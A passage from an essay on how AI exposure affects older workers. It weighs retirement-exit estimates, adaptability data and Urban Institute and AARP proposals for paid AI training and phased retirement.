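
Older workers in exposed jobs still stop working less often than others, and Sanzenbacher's estimated effect of AI exposure is small compared with the differences linked to pay and physical work. If 11.7 percent of workers stopped each year from age 55 onward and none came back, the average worker would work about 6.6 of the 12 years until 67. Raising the exit rate by half a percentage point would shorten that by about two months. The increase predicted for programmers, the largest among the six occupations in the brief, would shorten it by about ten months.

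These averages are small because most people lose nothing. The few who lose their jobs may lose five years of pay, as Carol did, which is far more than the two-month average.

Defenders of the plan can also point out that many exposed workers have more to fall back on. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed US workers are in jobs whose holders are, on average, well placed to move to other work. Another 6.1 million are not, because of limited savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local jobs. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women.

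Sanzenbacher describes the top 40 percent of earners as "those most exposed to AI", but exposure is only moderately correlated with pay. Many clerical workers earn too little for the plan to raise their retirement age. They would still be the most likely to claim at 62 because they had no savings, and a 22 percent cut in 2032 would hurt them more than it would hurt a retired software engineer.

### Training and paid practice time

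An Urban Institute brief, written with AARP's backing and released in January 2026, offers the most detailed suggestions for helping older workers. It recommends more teaching of digital and AI skills, more training by employers, and paid time for older workers to experiment with AI tools, according to BenefitsPRO's *Older workers urged to embrace AI to extend their careers* (2026).

Letting older workers train during paid hours would solve part of the problem that they have little time left to benefit from what they learn. The accountant two years from retirement would have lost four hours by learning an AI tool in her own time. If she learns it at work, her employer bears that loss, which is small enough that many employers might accept it. They would also get someone who can check the tool's answers. Hailey D'Elia, who co-wrote the brief, told AARP that young people take AI's answers back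 to older colleagues who know the subject.

The Urban Institute's study is based on interviews with business leaders, AI experts and training providers, according to AARP's *Guiding AI Forward*. Interviews are a good way to find out what employers want, but they can't show whether such training helps a 60-year-old keep her job longer.

AARP Foundation's *Helping Older Workers Thrive With New Skills* describes an earlier program for low-wage workers, which wasn't about AI. The foundation reimbursed small businesses for training older staff if the businesses promised those workers raises. All 308 workers who finished the training got raises, averaging $3 an hour. Raises were a condition of the money, so everyone getting one shows only that employers kept their promise. It is more encouraging that three-quarters got more than the promised minimum. The foundation doesn't compare these workers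 with similar workers who weren't trained, or report how long they stayed in their jobs.

David Neumark, who co-wrote the study on cognitive decline, suggested flexible hours and phased retirement to Rogelberg. These might keep people in work if they are tired of working full-time, like those who told reporters they were leaving because of AI. But like paid practice time, they are available only to people who still have an employer. AARP points out that job seekers may be unable to afford a course, or may not have the computer or broadband they need to take one at home.
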